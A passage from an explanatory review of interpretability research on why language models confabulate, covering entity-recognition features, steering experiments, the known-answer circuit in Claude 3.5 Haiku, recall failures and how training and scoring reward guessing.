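| Changing one fact about an entity without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) argues that a good interpretability score can come from structure in the input text, which even a transformer with random weights may preserve.

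Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of directions will contain some that match a given concept by chance. The separation score is open to this problem because it is used to select the best feature from the dictionaries of every layer. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the features had to work for four types of entity and also separated names that were not used to choose them. On 800 such names, Che and Li measured an AUROC of 0.87 for the known-entity feature and 0.75 for the unknown-entity feature. AUROC is the probability that a feature ranks a random known name and a random unknown name in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.

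The steering results still hold despite these doubts because they don't require the autoencoder to have found a true feature. Adding a vector to the activations tests how the model responds, wherever the vector came from. Directions associated with recognition can make the chat model abstain, make it answer about an invented player and change its attention to a name. However, the nearly random dictionary also did well at changing facts, so successful steering can't show that either direction is one of the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of autoencoders.

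### Recognition without abstention

Evidence for a separate recognition signal no longer comes only from autoencoders. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of twelve models from four families, using questions in Polish about real and invented people and places. In the largest model of each family, the classifiers separated real from invented names with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. A classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so spelling may explain part of this result.

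Only one of those four models, Google's Gemma-4-12B, ever abstained, and it declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers without refusing, although their activations differed between invented and real names. A model can thus represent that a name is unfamiliar and still confabulate, because nothing in its training connected that signal to abstaining.

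Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4-12B along the average difference between well-known and unfamiliar athletes. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal and mostly produced gibberish.

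The steering vectors were about 39% and 13% as long as the activation vectors, much shorter than those used on Gemma 2. This makes spillover a less likely explanation, although Brzezinka applied them at every position and tested them on the same athletes used to derive the direction.

Detecting an unfamiliar name does not always provide a way to control the response. In Gemma 2 2B, Galeone and colleagues perfectly separated questions about invented places such as "Norlandia" from questions about real ones, but steering along the average difference between the two made the model fabricate more. One autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change the refusals.

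This does not contradict the original steering result, because this feature came from layer 22, whereas the directions Ferrando and colleagues used came from layers 13 and 15. Two of the main heads that extract attributes are in layers 18 and 20, so a change at layer 22 may come too late to affect them.

Other researchers have begun to use such directions. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, extracted directions linked to fabricated facts about unknown entities and used them to steer models with little disruption. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, turned steering into a training method for reducing hallucination. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the known-entity and unknown-entity features as part of a method for making a model forget.

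### Detecting false answers with autoencoders

Recognising a name is not enough to answer correctly, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They used an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, and excluded questions it declined to answer. The best feature, measured just before the answer began, had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responded to phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". The model therefore had some internal sign of uncertainty even on questions it then answered wrongly.

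An autoencoder may not be the best way to detect whether a model recognizes an entity. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) looked for entity recognition in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. The best autoencoder feature had an AUROC of 0.81, and a simple classifier trained directly on the activations had 0.89, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that the apparent advantage of autoencoders often disappears when they are compared with stronger alternatives. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Gemma 2 features could identify answerable questions. Classifiers trained directly on the activations did better on the kind of data they were trained on, but neither method transferred reliably to other kinds.

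Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluSAE* that they detect hallucinations in Gemma 2 9B better than earlier methods do. Their method finds the layers where activations for false answers move away from those for true ones, selects the 100 features that most favour the wrong answer over the right one, and trains a classifier on them. They conclude that a few strong features drive hallucinations, rather than diffuse noise, which would count against read-out interference from many small overlaps. But their autoencoder allows only about 30 of its 131,072 features to be active at once, so it would tend to show differences concentrated in a few features whatever their cause.

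### Recognition errors and overlap

Ferrando and colleagues used steering to create an artificial recognition error and showed that a confabulation could follow. They did not investigate whether overlap with other features causes such errors without steering.

Their examples are slight evidence against the simplest interference account, in which resemblance to a known name is enough to cause a recognition error. "Michael Joordan" is almost the same as a famous name and probably has a similar vector early in the network, yet it activated the unknown-entity feature. However, the researchers chose these examples as illustrations, and a misspelling may be an unusually clear sign that a name is unfamiliar.

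The songs released after the training cutoff would make a better test. The known-entity feature was active on 6% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 13% in Llama 3.1 8B and 22% in Gemma 2 9B. Some of these titles probably also belong to older songs or appeared in the training data, but others may be real recognition errors. A researcher could check whether the vectors for these titles lie unusually close to those of known songs, remove the shared component and see whether the feature switches off. But the autoencoder also reads overlapping directions, so the feature could activate on a title that the model's later layers would not treat as familiar. Removing the overlap would therefore be evidence for interference only if it also made the model abstain.

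## The known-answer circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Steering Gemma 2 showed that recognising a name can affect whether a model abstains, but not which features produce the recognition signal or how it reaches the response. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced both in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write.

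### Attribution graphs

Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led a model to produce a particular token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain how to build one in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the model's MLPs instead of reconstructing its own input. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

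For each prompt, the researchers then build a replacement model in which the transcoder takes the place of the MLPs. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. In the replacement model, the direct effect of feature *s* on feature *t* is

effect = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

and a feature becomes active when its inputs add up to more than its threshold. A negative weight means that *s* suppresses *t*.

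The replacement model may not work the same way as the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuits they found by changing feature activations in Haiku itself and checking how its output changed.

### Declining by default

The first test used an invented person, Michael Batkin. When Haiku continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as ordinary text, it wrote "Pickleball". Pretraining encourages such guesses because sentences like this nearly always continue with a sport. But when a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

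The graph for the start of this apology contains two competing pathways. Features related to sport made the model more likely to name a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect and made it more likely to apologise.

The can't-answer features usually respond to text in which an AI assistant lacks the information it needs or questions the premise of a request. In the Batkin conversation, they received direct input from features that are active in almost any conversation with a user, so the model seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names activated them further. The unfamiliar-name features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since one of their inputs was a general feature for first names.

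When the user asked about Michael Jordan instead, the model answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activated features that represent known entities and known answers (both called "known-answer features" below), and these suppressed the can't-answer features.

The model declines to answer unless the known-answer features are active enough to override this default. It therefore doesn't have to detect that it lacks an answer. The table shows what happened when Lindsey and colleagues changed these features, including for the two questions about researchers' papers.

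| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | None | Declines |
| Batkin's sport | Known-answer features activated | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | None | "Basketball" |
| Jordan's sport | Known-answer features inhibited | Sometimes responds with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Unfamiliar-name features activated | Does not decline |
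| A paper by Josh Batson | None | Declines |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Known-answer features activated | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | None | Names the wrong paper |
| A paper by Karpathy | Known-answer features strongly inhibited | Eventually declines |

Most of these results fit the proposed circuit. The random choice of sport makes sense if the known-answer features only permit an answer and don't supply one. However, activating the unfamiliar-name features should have made the model decline the Jordan question, and it didn't. As in the Gemma experiments, the researchers also had to change the features by much more than their natural activations to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

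### Karpathy and Batson

Batson's name had much the same effect as Batkin's. Two features for unfamiliar names and the can't-answer features were active, but none of the known-answer features were. For Karpathy, several of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the features that would have made the model decline.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features were active because the model recognised Karpathy's name. This would be a recognition error, in which the model treats familiarity with a name as knowledge of the answer.

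Inhibiting the known-answer features made the model decline, which shows that it needed them to answer but not that they were active by mistake. Declining is the default, so inhibiting these features would probably make the model less likely to answer even if it could recall the title. Inhibition had this effect with Jordan, whose sport the model could certainly recall. The evidence for a recognition error is that the features were active and the answer was still wrong.

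Even this leaves open another explanation: Haiku may have stored one of Karpathy's titles but failed to retrieve it. The known-answer features would then have accurately reflected what the model had stored, but not whether it could retrieve the title on this attempt. Lindsey and colleagues do not report rewording the request for his papers.

In the Gemma experiments, the name came before the rest of the question, so the recognition features could respond only to the name. In the question to Haiku, the request for a paper came before the name, so in principle the model could have checked whether it could recall any papers by Karpathy, but apparently it didn't do so reliably. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the circuit that estimates whether the model can answer may be separate from the one that retrieves the answer. If so, the known-answer features would predict whether retrieval will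 succeed, without using its result.

### Three possible causes

Why were the known-answer features active enough for the model to answer? A simplified version of the circuit, with invented numbers, shows where different causes would act. Let the activity of the can't-answer features be

*C* = 1 + 0.5*U* − 2*K*

with negative values set to zero. Here 1 is the default input, *U* is the activity of the unfamiliar-name features and *K* is that of the known-answer features. Suppose the model declines whenever *C* is above 0.5. For Batson, *U* is 1 and *K* is 0, so *C* is 1.5 and the model declines. For Jordan, *U* is 0 and *K* is 1, so *C* is 0 and the model answers. For Karpathy, *U* is 0 and *K* is 0.3, so *C* is 0.4 and the model answers.

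One possible cause is that the model learned in training to activate the known-answer features for every familiar name. This rule works well on average if the model can answer most training questions about familiar names. Karpathy's *K* of 0.3 would then come from his name alone, and the rule would fail in his case.

Another possibility is a threshold that favours answering. A *K* of 0.3 might correctly indicate that the model is unlikely to know the answer, but training might have set the threshold too high for *C* to reach. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would make the model decline the Karpathy question, but also questions with a similar *K* that it could have answered correctly.

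Under the interference hypothesis, a third possible cause is stray activation from overlapping features. Suppose Karpathy's name contributes only 0.1 to *K*, and the other 0.2 comes from features for deep learning or famous papers whose directions happen to overlap with those of the known-answer features. Without the overlap, *C* would be 0.8 and the model would decline to answer.

These causes can also act together. A small amount of stray activation matters more if the threshold is lenient, for example. But they make different predictions:

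| Test | Crude rule | Lenient threshold | Stray activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure known-answer activity on many questions | High for familiar names, even if the model lacks the fact | Lower when the model lacks the fact, but still enough for it to answer | Sometimes high for no apparent reason |
| Delete the connections that caused the activity and measure the loss on a large sample of conversations | Loss rises | Loss rises | Loss stays the same or falls |
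| Train the model again from a different starting point | Similar errors | Similar errors | Different errors, unless the data shapes the overlap |

Lindsey and colleagues did not run any of these tests, but their examples are relevant to the first. Known-answer activity was strongest for Jordan, weaker for Karpathy and absent for Batson, which matches how well known the three men are. A crude rule would produce this order, while accidental overlap could do so only by coincidence. Batkin shares a first name with Jordan, but his name did not register as known. These four names are only slight evidence for the crude rule.

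The weak activity for Karpathy is also consistent with a lenient threshold. Testing this would require measuring how active the features are when the model correctly answers questions about people roughly as well known as Karpathy. If their activity is usually just as weak, a stricter threshold would suppress many correct answers, and the problem would be that the signal doesn't distinguish what the model knows from what it doesn't.

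### What the graphs can miss

Lindsey and colleagues found their attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their case studies from examples where the method had worked, and they describe them as a biased sample. Their results show that this circuit exists in Haiku, but not what share of its false answers recognition errors cause. Anthropic released Haiku in October 2024 as a lightweight model, and the researchers expected more advanced models to have more sophisticated circuits for judging their own knowledge.

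The replacement model is also imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues report an average reconstruction error of 21.7% for the largest Haiku transcoder. When they made the same change to a replacement model and to the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so a graph for Haiku could not explain an effect like the one found in Gemma 2, where recognising a name changed how strongly some attention heads attended to it.

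Suppressed features are also hard to find. A graph normally includes only active features, but a false answer may occur because the can't-answer features are inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing questions about known and unknown names. That works once someone suspects which features are missing, but there are millions of inactive features to choose from.

Attribution graphs are particularly poor at identifying interference. According to Olah and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers began to study them mainly to avoid interference weights, the unwanted connections that overlap creates between features. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that leads a smaller model to name a game, and found that many of its largest weights connected it to apparently unrelated features. A graph for a single prompt leaves out most such weights because inactive features have no effect.

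This makes the graph easier to read, but some interference can remain in it. If an interference weight connects two features that are both active in the Karpathy question, its effect appears in the graph just like that of a useful weight. If the interference comes from hundreds of tiny effects, pruning will probably remove most of them, since it typically removes about nine-tenths of the graph's nodes. If the transcoder doesn't reproduce the interference, it becomes part of the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. An attribution graph could therefore omit stray activation of the known-answer features, or include it without any sign that it was accidental.

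Ameisen and colleagues also tried to filter out interference weights across all prompts by favoring connections between features that are often active together. They warn that this can miss important connections through which one feature consistently keeps another inactive. The known-answer features suppress the can't-answer features in this way, so the filter could discard the central connection in the circuit.

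A better test is to delete a connection and measure the loss, which *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. One part of this model's response to the token "IN" most strongly favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection only ever makes the predictions worse, so it is a real interference weight. It is firmer evidence that such weights exist outside toy networks than the earlier resemblance between plots.

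However, it had little effect on the model's output because other pathways outweighed it. It was about a thousandth as influential as the most influential connections from the same token. Across the whole model, the most influential connections were overwhelmingly helpful, and they were about ten times as influential as any harmful one. If the same is true of larger models, a single interference weight would rarely determine an answer by itself. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, and questions about obscure facts could be exceptions. The paper also notes that Anthropic's researchers had no further evidence when they earlier identified unused weights in Haiku as interference.

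### Later studies of answering and abstaining

The balance between answering and declining looks different in other models. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They compared the score of the most likely first token of an answer with that of the most likely first token of an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the difference between these scores correctly predicted whether the model would answer. On unanswerable questions, the answer token scored higher 27% of the time on average, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

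To find the components that promote answering or abstaining, they gave every attention head and MLP an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to make answering more likely on answerable questions and less likely on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed all the gates open, and in another they pushed them all closed. The components whose gates did not move as pushed made up a median of 5.2% of each model. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

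Haiku declines by default unless evidence of knowledge overrides this, whereas these ten models first build up a tendency to answer, which signs that the question is unanswerable have to override. Different fine-tuning could explain this difference, but so could the different research methods, since a single MLP contains many features that may have opposite effects.

A 1,000-fold amplification of the later components that promote abstention left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged, whereas a 10-fold amplification of those that promote answering almost eliminated mistaken abstentions. The gating procedure may partly explain why the first change had so little effect. It labels a component as promoting abstention if switching it off helps to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, but such a component doesn't necessarily favour abstention on the questions where the model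 should abstain.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the activity of the selected components. It was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own preference at deciding when to answer, and it made 2.5 times fewer mistaken abstentions. The components contained information about whether a question was answerable, but the model lost some of it when adding their effects. This suggests that the models combine useful evidence badly, which is closer to a crude rule than to a badly placed threshold. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not measure overlap between features, and interference might be one reason for the loss.

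Their questions also differ from the one about Karpathy because some have no definite answer and others come with a passage or set of documents that lacks the necessary information. None of the three sets was designed to test whether a model can recognise that it doesn't know an obscure but real fact.

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes some errors to poor control over answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemma 2's false answers were linked to strong, misleading associations that the model failed to suppress, rather than to a lack of the right fact. The finding resembles the competition between pathways in Haiku, but it doesn't show whether overlapping features strengthened the misleading associations.

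Anthropic's work on this question may slow down. Its interpretability team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had shifted towards research that could help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. This includes investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour, which could cover individual confabulations. But finding and deleting the interference weights that affect Haiku's known-answer features would require much of the detailed decomposition that is no longer the team's main focus. Researchers elsewhere could try the same test on an open model if it declines questions about unfamiliar names.

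## Facts the model holds but fails to recall

Claude 3.5 Haiku may have stored the title of one of Karpathy's papers but failed to retrieve it. Asking again in different words would have been a simple way to investigate. If a model gets a question wrong but a reworded version right, it probably has the fact stored.

### Asking the same question again

Kim and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They put factual questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They then asked each question again in 30 paraphrases that gave no extra hints, combined with three instructions (such as to give only a concise answer) and five decoding settings. That makes 450 attempts per question. They sorted the questions that the model first got wrong into three groups:

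- **Semantic illusion:** at least one attempt gives the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no attempt is right, but in at least one the model expresses doubt or declines to answer.
- **Confabulation:** every attempt gives a wrong answer without any sign of doubt.

This sense of "confabulation" is narrower than the usual one, which also covers most semantic illusions. We can call the narrower class "persistent errors".

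With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were persistent and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding a fourth instruction, which allowed the model to say "I don't know", cut persistent errors to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%. Semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64%. One expression of doubt reclassifies a question, so the models may still have answered most versions of these questions confidently.

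Ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30, with agreement of about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Further attempts can change a label from persistent error to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of persistent errors is an upper limit on how often the model cannot recall the fact.

The test can count a lucky guess as knowledge, though. If each attempt were an independent guess with a 1% chance of being right, 450 attempts would produce at least one right answer 99% of the time. Real attempts are far from independent, because a model often repeats the same guess. But the right answer to a typical semantic illusion appeared in only 17% of the versions for Gemma and 13% for Llama, which is about what guessing among six or seven plausible answers would achieve. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable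 on average, which is evidence against hidden hints but not against lucky guesses.

### Which errors can other methods correct?

If semantic illusions and persistent errors have different causes, the same methods should give different results on each. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers, giving each method only the original question. The table shows the average results for methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty.

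| | Persistent errors | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, with "I don't know" allowed in the labelling | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, of those detected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected, with "I don't know" allowed in the labelling | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The difference in correction is large and consistent, but the differences in detection are less certain because miss rates varied widely between methods. Methods based on the model's internal activations detected persistent errors better than those that relied on signs of doubt in its wording.

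Methods that supplied outside information did best on persistent errors, but corrected only about 20% of them. If the model lacked these facts, supplying them should have corrected more errors, unless the methods often supplied the wrong information. Few researchers check for recall failures before adding outside knowledge. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 15% concluded that errors required new knowledge, and most of these had not tested whether rewording was enough.

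### Stored facts and missing facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used a stricter test that requires a model to be right most of the time. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the preceding part of the Wikipedia passage, about 100 words on average, and had it either complete the fact or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of eight attempts at either task. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage. For example, they used two wordings of the question of where Oasis played its first gig, and two of the reverse question, which band first played at the Boardwalk.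 They asked the four questions both with reasoning, where the model writes intermediate text before it answers, and without it.

The last column of the table is calculated from the others. It shows what share of the facts the model could not recall, even with reasoning, were stored in the model.

| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly | Failures due to recall |
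|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 13% |

The strongest models fail mostly on facts that they can reproduce in a familiar context. The smallest models fail mostly on facts that they can't reproduce at all, which is consistent with the limits on how much they can store.

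These shares probably overstate how often recall is to blame for an ordinary wrong answer. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests that include a helpful passage, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions. When the larger models answered without reasoning, 40% to 50% of their failures involved only the reverse questions. The passage may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues chose facts they judged hard to guess.

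Recall was worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

Calderon and colleagues also conclude that recall does not necessarily improve with size. From Gemma 3 4B to 27B, the share of all facts that were stored but not recalled rose slightly, from 28.9% to 31.6%. However, the larger model had stored many more facts and recalled a larger share of them. It failed to recall 41% of its stored facts, compared with 67% for the smaller model.

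Calderon and colleagues compared questions that followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the tests compared overall success rates. If a model answers 50 questions correctly only with the first wording and another 50 only with the second, the rates are identical even though 100 answers depend on the wording. Calderon and colleagues also compared only two wordings at a time, whereas Kim and colleagues looked for a single success among hundreds of attempts.

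### Answers that the model never gives

A model may favour the right answer internally and still not produce it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues tested this in *Inside-Out* (2025) with roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

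They then scored every candidate in several ways and measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would answer "True" when asked whether a candidate was correct. Another came from a simple classifier that they had trained on the model's activations for separate questions. On average, the classifier did 40% better than the best output-based score, though the advantage ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

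In one example, the researchers asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Probability of giving the answer | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | almost 0 | 0.465 |

The classifier ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, but the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. For 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never given it. Asking the model again would probably not produce these answers, so some persistent errors may also be failures of recall.

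The classifier might partly have learned which answers are plausible for a kind of question, without drawing on the particular fact. In the Volvo example, it could pick the right answer by preferring one that repeats a name from the question. But plausibility is less likely to be enough for questions about spouses or authors, where many names are equally plausible.

### How reasoning helps recall

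Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to reason had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of facts that had failed the storage test. Reasoning also made these models answer correctly more consistently over repeated attempts, so it did more than widen their range of guesses.

Each question required only one fact, so it is not obvious why reasoning would help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identified two ways it does. First, extra text gives the model more computation, regardless of the text's content. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on a version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second dataset. Writing the sentence only once helped less, and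 on SimpleQA the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

Second, recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall. When the researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning first, it gave a wrong name. When it could reason, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the researchers gave it the list with the answer removed, but failed when they replaced the list with meaningless text of similar length.

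Reasoning before answering can also go wrong, because the model may recall false facts as it reasons. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

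Models don't automatically reason in the way that best helps recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that an instruction to think step by step improved factual recall in models already trained to reason, although such models don't need the instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions could also improve their recall.

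### Errors from sampling

Even if the right answer is the most probable one, the model may not give it. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable next token. Sampling chooses at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours probable tokens. At temperature *T*, a token with probability *p* has a chance proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the capital of Australia, and each answer is a single token:

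| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 45% | 62% | 100% |
| Sydney | 30% | 28% | 0% |
| Melbourne | 15% | 7% | 0% |
| Perth | 10% | 3% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the model is wrong more often than not, although its most probable answer is right. Greedy decoding removes this kind of error, but if the most probable answer is wrong, as with the Volvo bus, the model gives it every time. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer when answers have several tokens. If "Lima" has a probability of 40% and "New York" and "New Orleans" have 30% each, greedy decoding starts with "New", which has a total probability of 60%.

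In the hidden-knowledge experiments, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average, and a single random answer at temperature 1 was right 13.3% of the time. Choosing the most probable complete answer out of 1,000 raised accuracy only slightly above greedy decoding, to 22.3%. Sampling therefore added about 8 percentage points of error, but greedy decoding still got nearly 79% of the questions wrong.

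Temperature had a smaller effect when models answered from a document instead of from memory. According to *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), a model's accuracy at its best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than 3 percentage points, and 40% of the set-ups were most accurate above temperature 0. Answers probably depend less on random sampling when the document contains them, so this result may not apply to closed-book questions.

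### Interference or a poor cue?

If rewording a question recovers the answer, and the answer wasn't a lucky guess, interference can't have erased the fact from storage. It may still have weakened the fact so much that only some wordings retrieve it.

Recalling a fact after the prompt is reworded is also consistent with read-out interference, because the new wording may leave the interfering features inactive. But the first wording might instead have activated the right fact too weakly, or triggered a learned association, as "B58" may do with BMW.

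A poor cue explains some of the recall results better than accidental interference does. A Wikipedia passage presumably activates many more features than a short question, and random interference grows with the number of active features, yet the passage makes recall easier. The same is true of listing the kings of Nepal. This evidence is not decisive, because the extra features are spread over many token positions, each with its own vector, and because related features can overlap helpfully, as they did for "Beatles" in the toy network.

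The difficulty of reverse questions is similar evidence. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions about facts it had stored, but 74% of reverse ones. The angle between two feature directions doesn't depend on their order, so overlap between Oasis and the Boardwalk can't by itself explain the difference. If the band mostly came before the venue in the training text, the model may have had less training in recalling the band from the venue. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models had some knowledge of the connection in both directions. Interference could still contribute, since the two questions activate different features and have different competing answers.

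None of these studies measured overlap between features. A direct test could use pairs of wordings of the same question, where the model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. For the wording that fails, researchers could remove the overlap with the wrong answer's features and see whether the model then answers correctly. They could also test whether strengthening the features for the question's subject fixes the answer. If only removing the overlap worked, that would be good evidence for read-out interference.

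### Different failures on different questions

Even one model's errors may need more than one explanation. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* sorted the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 groups, each made up of features that respond to similar tasks, then compared true and false answers on two sets of questions. When the model answered falsely on TruthfulQA, it failed to suppress misleading associations. On NQ-Open, which consists of direct factual questions, false answers came with poor coordination between groups involved in recalling facts. For example, a group for geographical knowledge and one for general fact retrieval were more closely linked when the answer was true.

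One group of features, which the researchers labelled "Country Identification", was more active in false answers on TruthfulQA but more active in true answers on NQ-Open. Strong recall therefore seems to help with direct questions but can hurt when the question suggests a familiar falsehood. Accuracy improved on both sets when the researchers strengthened the groups associated with true answers and suppressed those associated with false ones.

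The two sets also differ in topic and style, which may account for some of the contrast. Poor coordination describes how recall failed on NQ-Open but not why. Either a weak cue or read-out interference could cause it.

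## How training and scoring reward guessing

A model that can't recall a fact, or never learned it, could say that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

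Some researchers argue that pretraining makes a model produce plausible guesses, and that the tests developers use afterwards give them little reason to train the model to stop guessing. This argument does not depend on whether features overlap.

### Why a good predictor makes up facts

Kalai and Vempala first made the argument about pretraining in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. If the training text doesn't state such a fact, a model can't infer it from the rest of the text.

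Suppose every statement in the training text is true, and 20% of the statements in new text of the same kind don't appear in the training text. A model that predicts new text well should then put about 20% of its probability on statements absent from its training text. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

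The model could avoid these errors by only repeating statements from its training text, but it would then predict new text less well, because it would put all its probability on statements that make up only 80% of that text. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability on average. A model that only repeats its training text is not calibrated in this sense.

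Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share. A statement taken out of the training text is new to the rest of the text only if it appeared exactly once. The share of training statements that appear once therefore estimates the share of future statements that will be new. A calibrated model trained on a large dataset can't have a rate of false statements much lower than this share.

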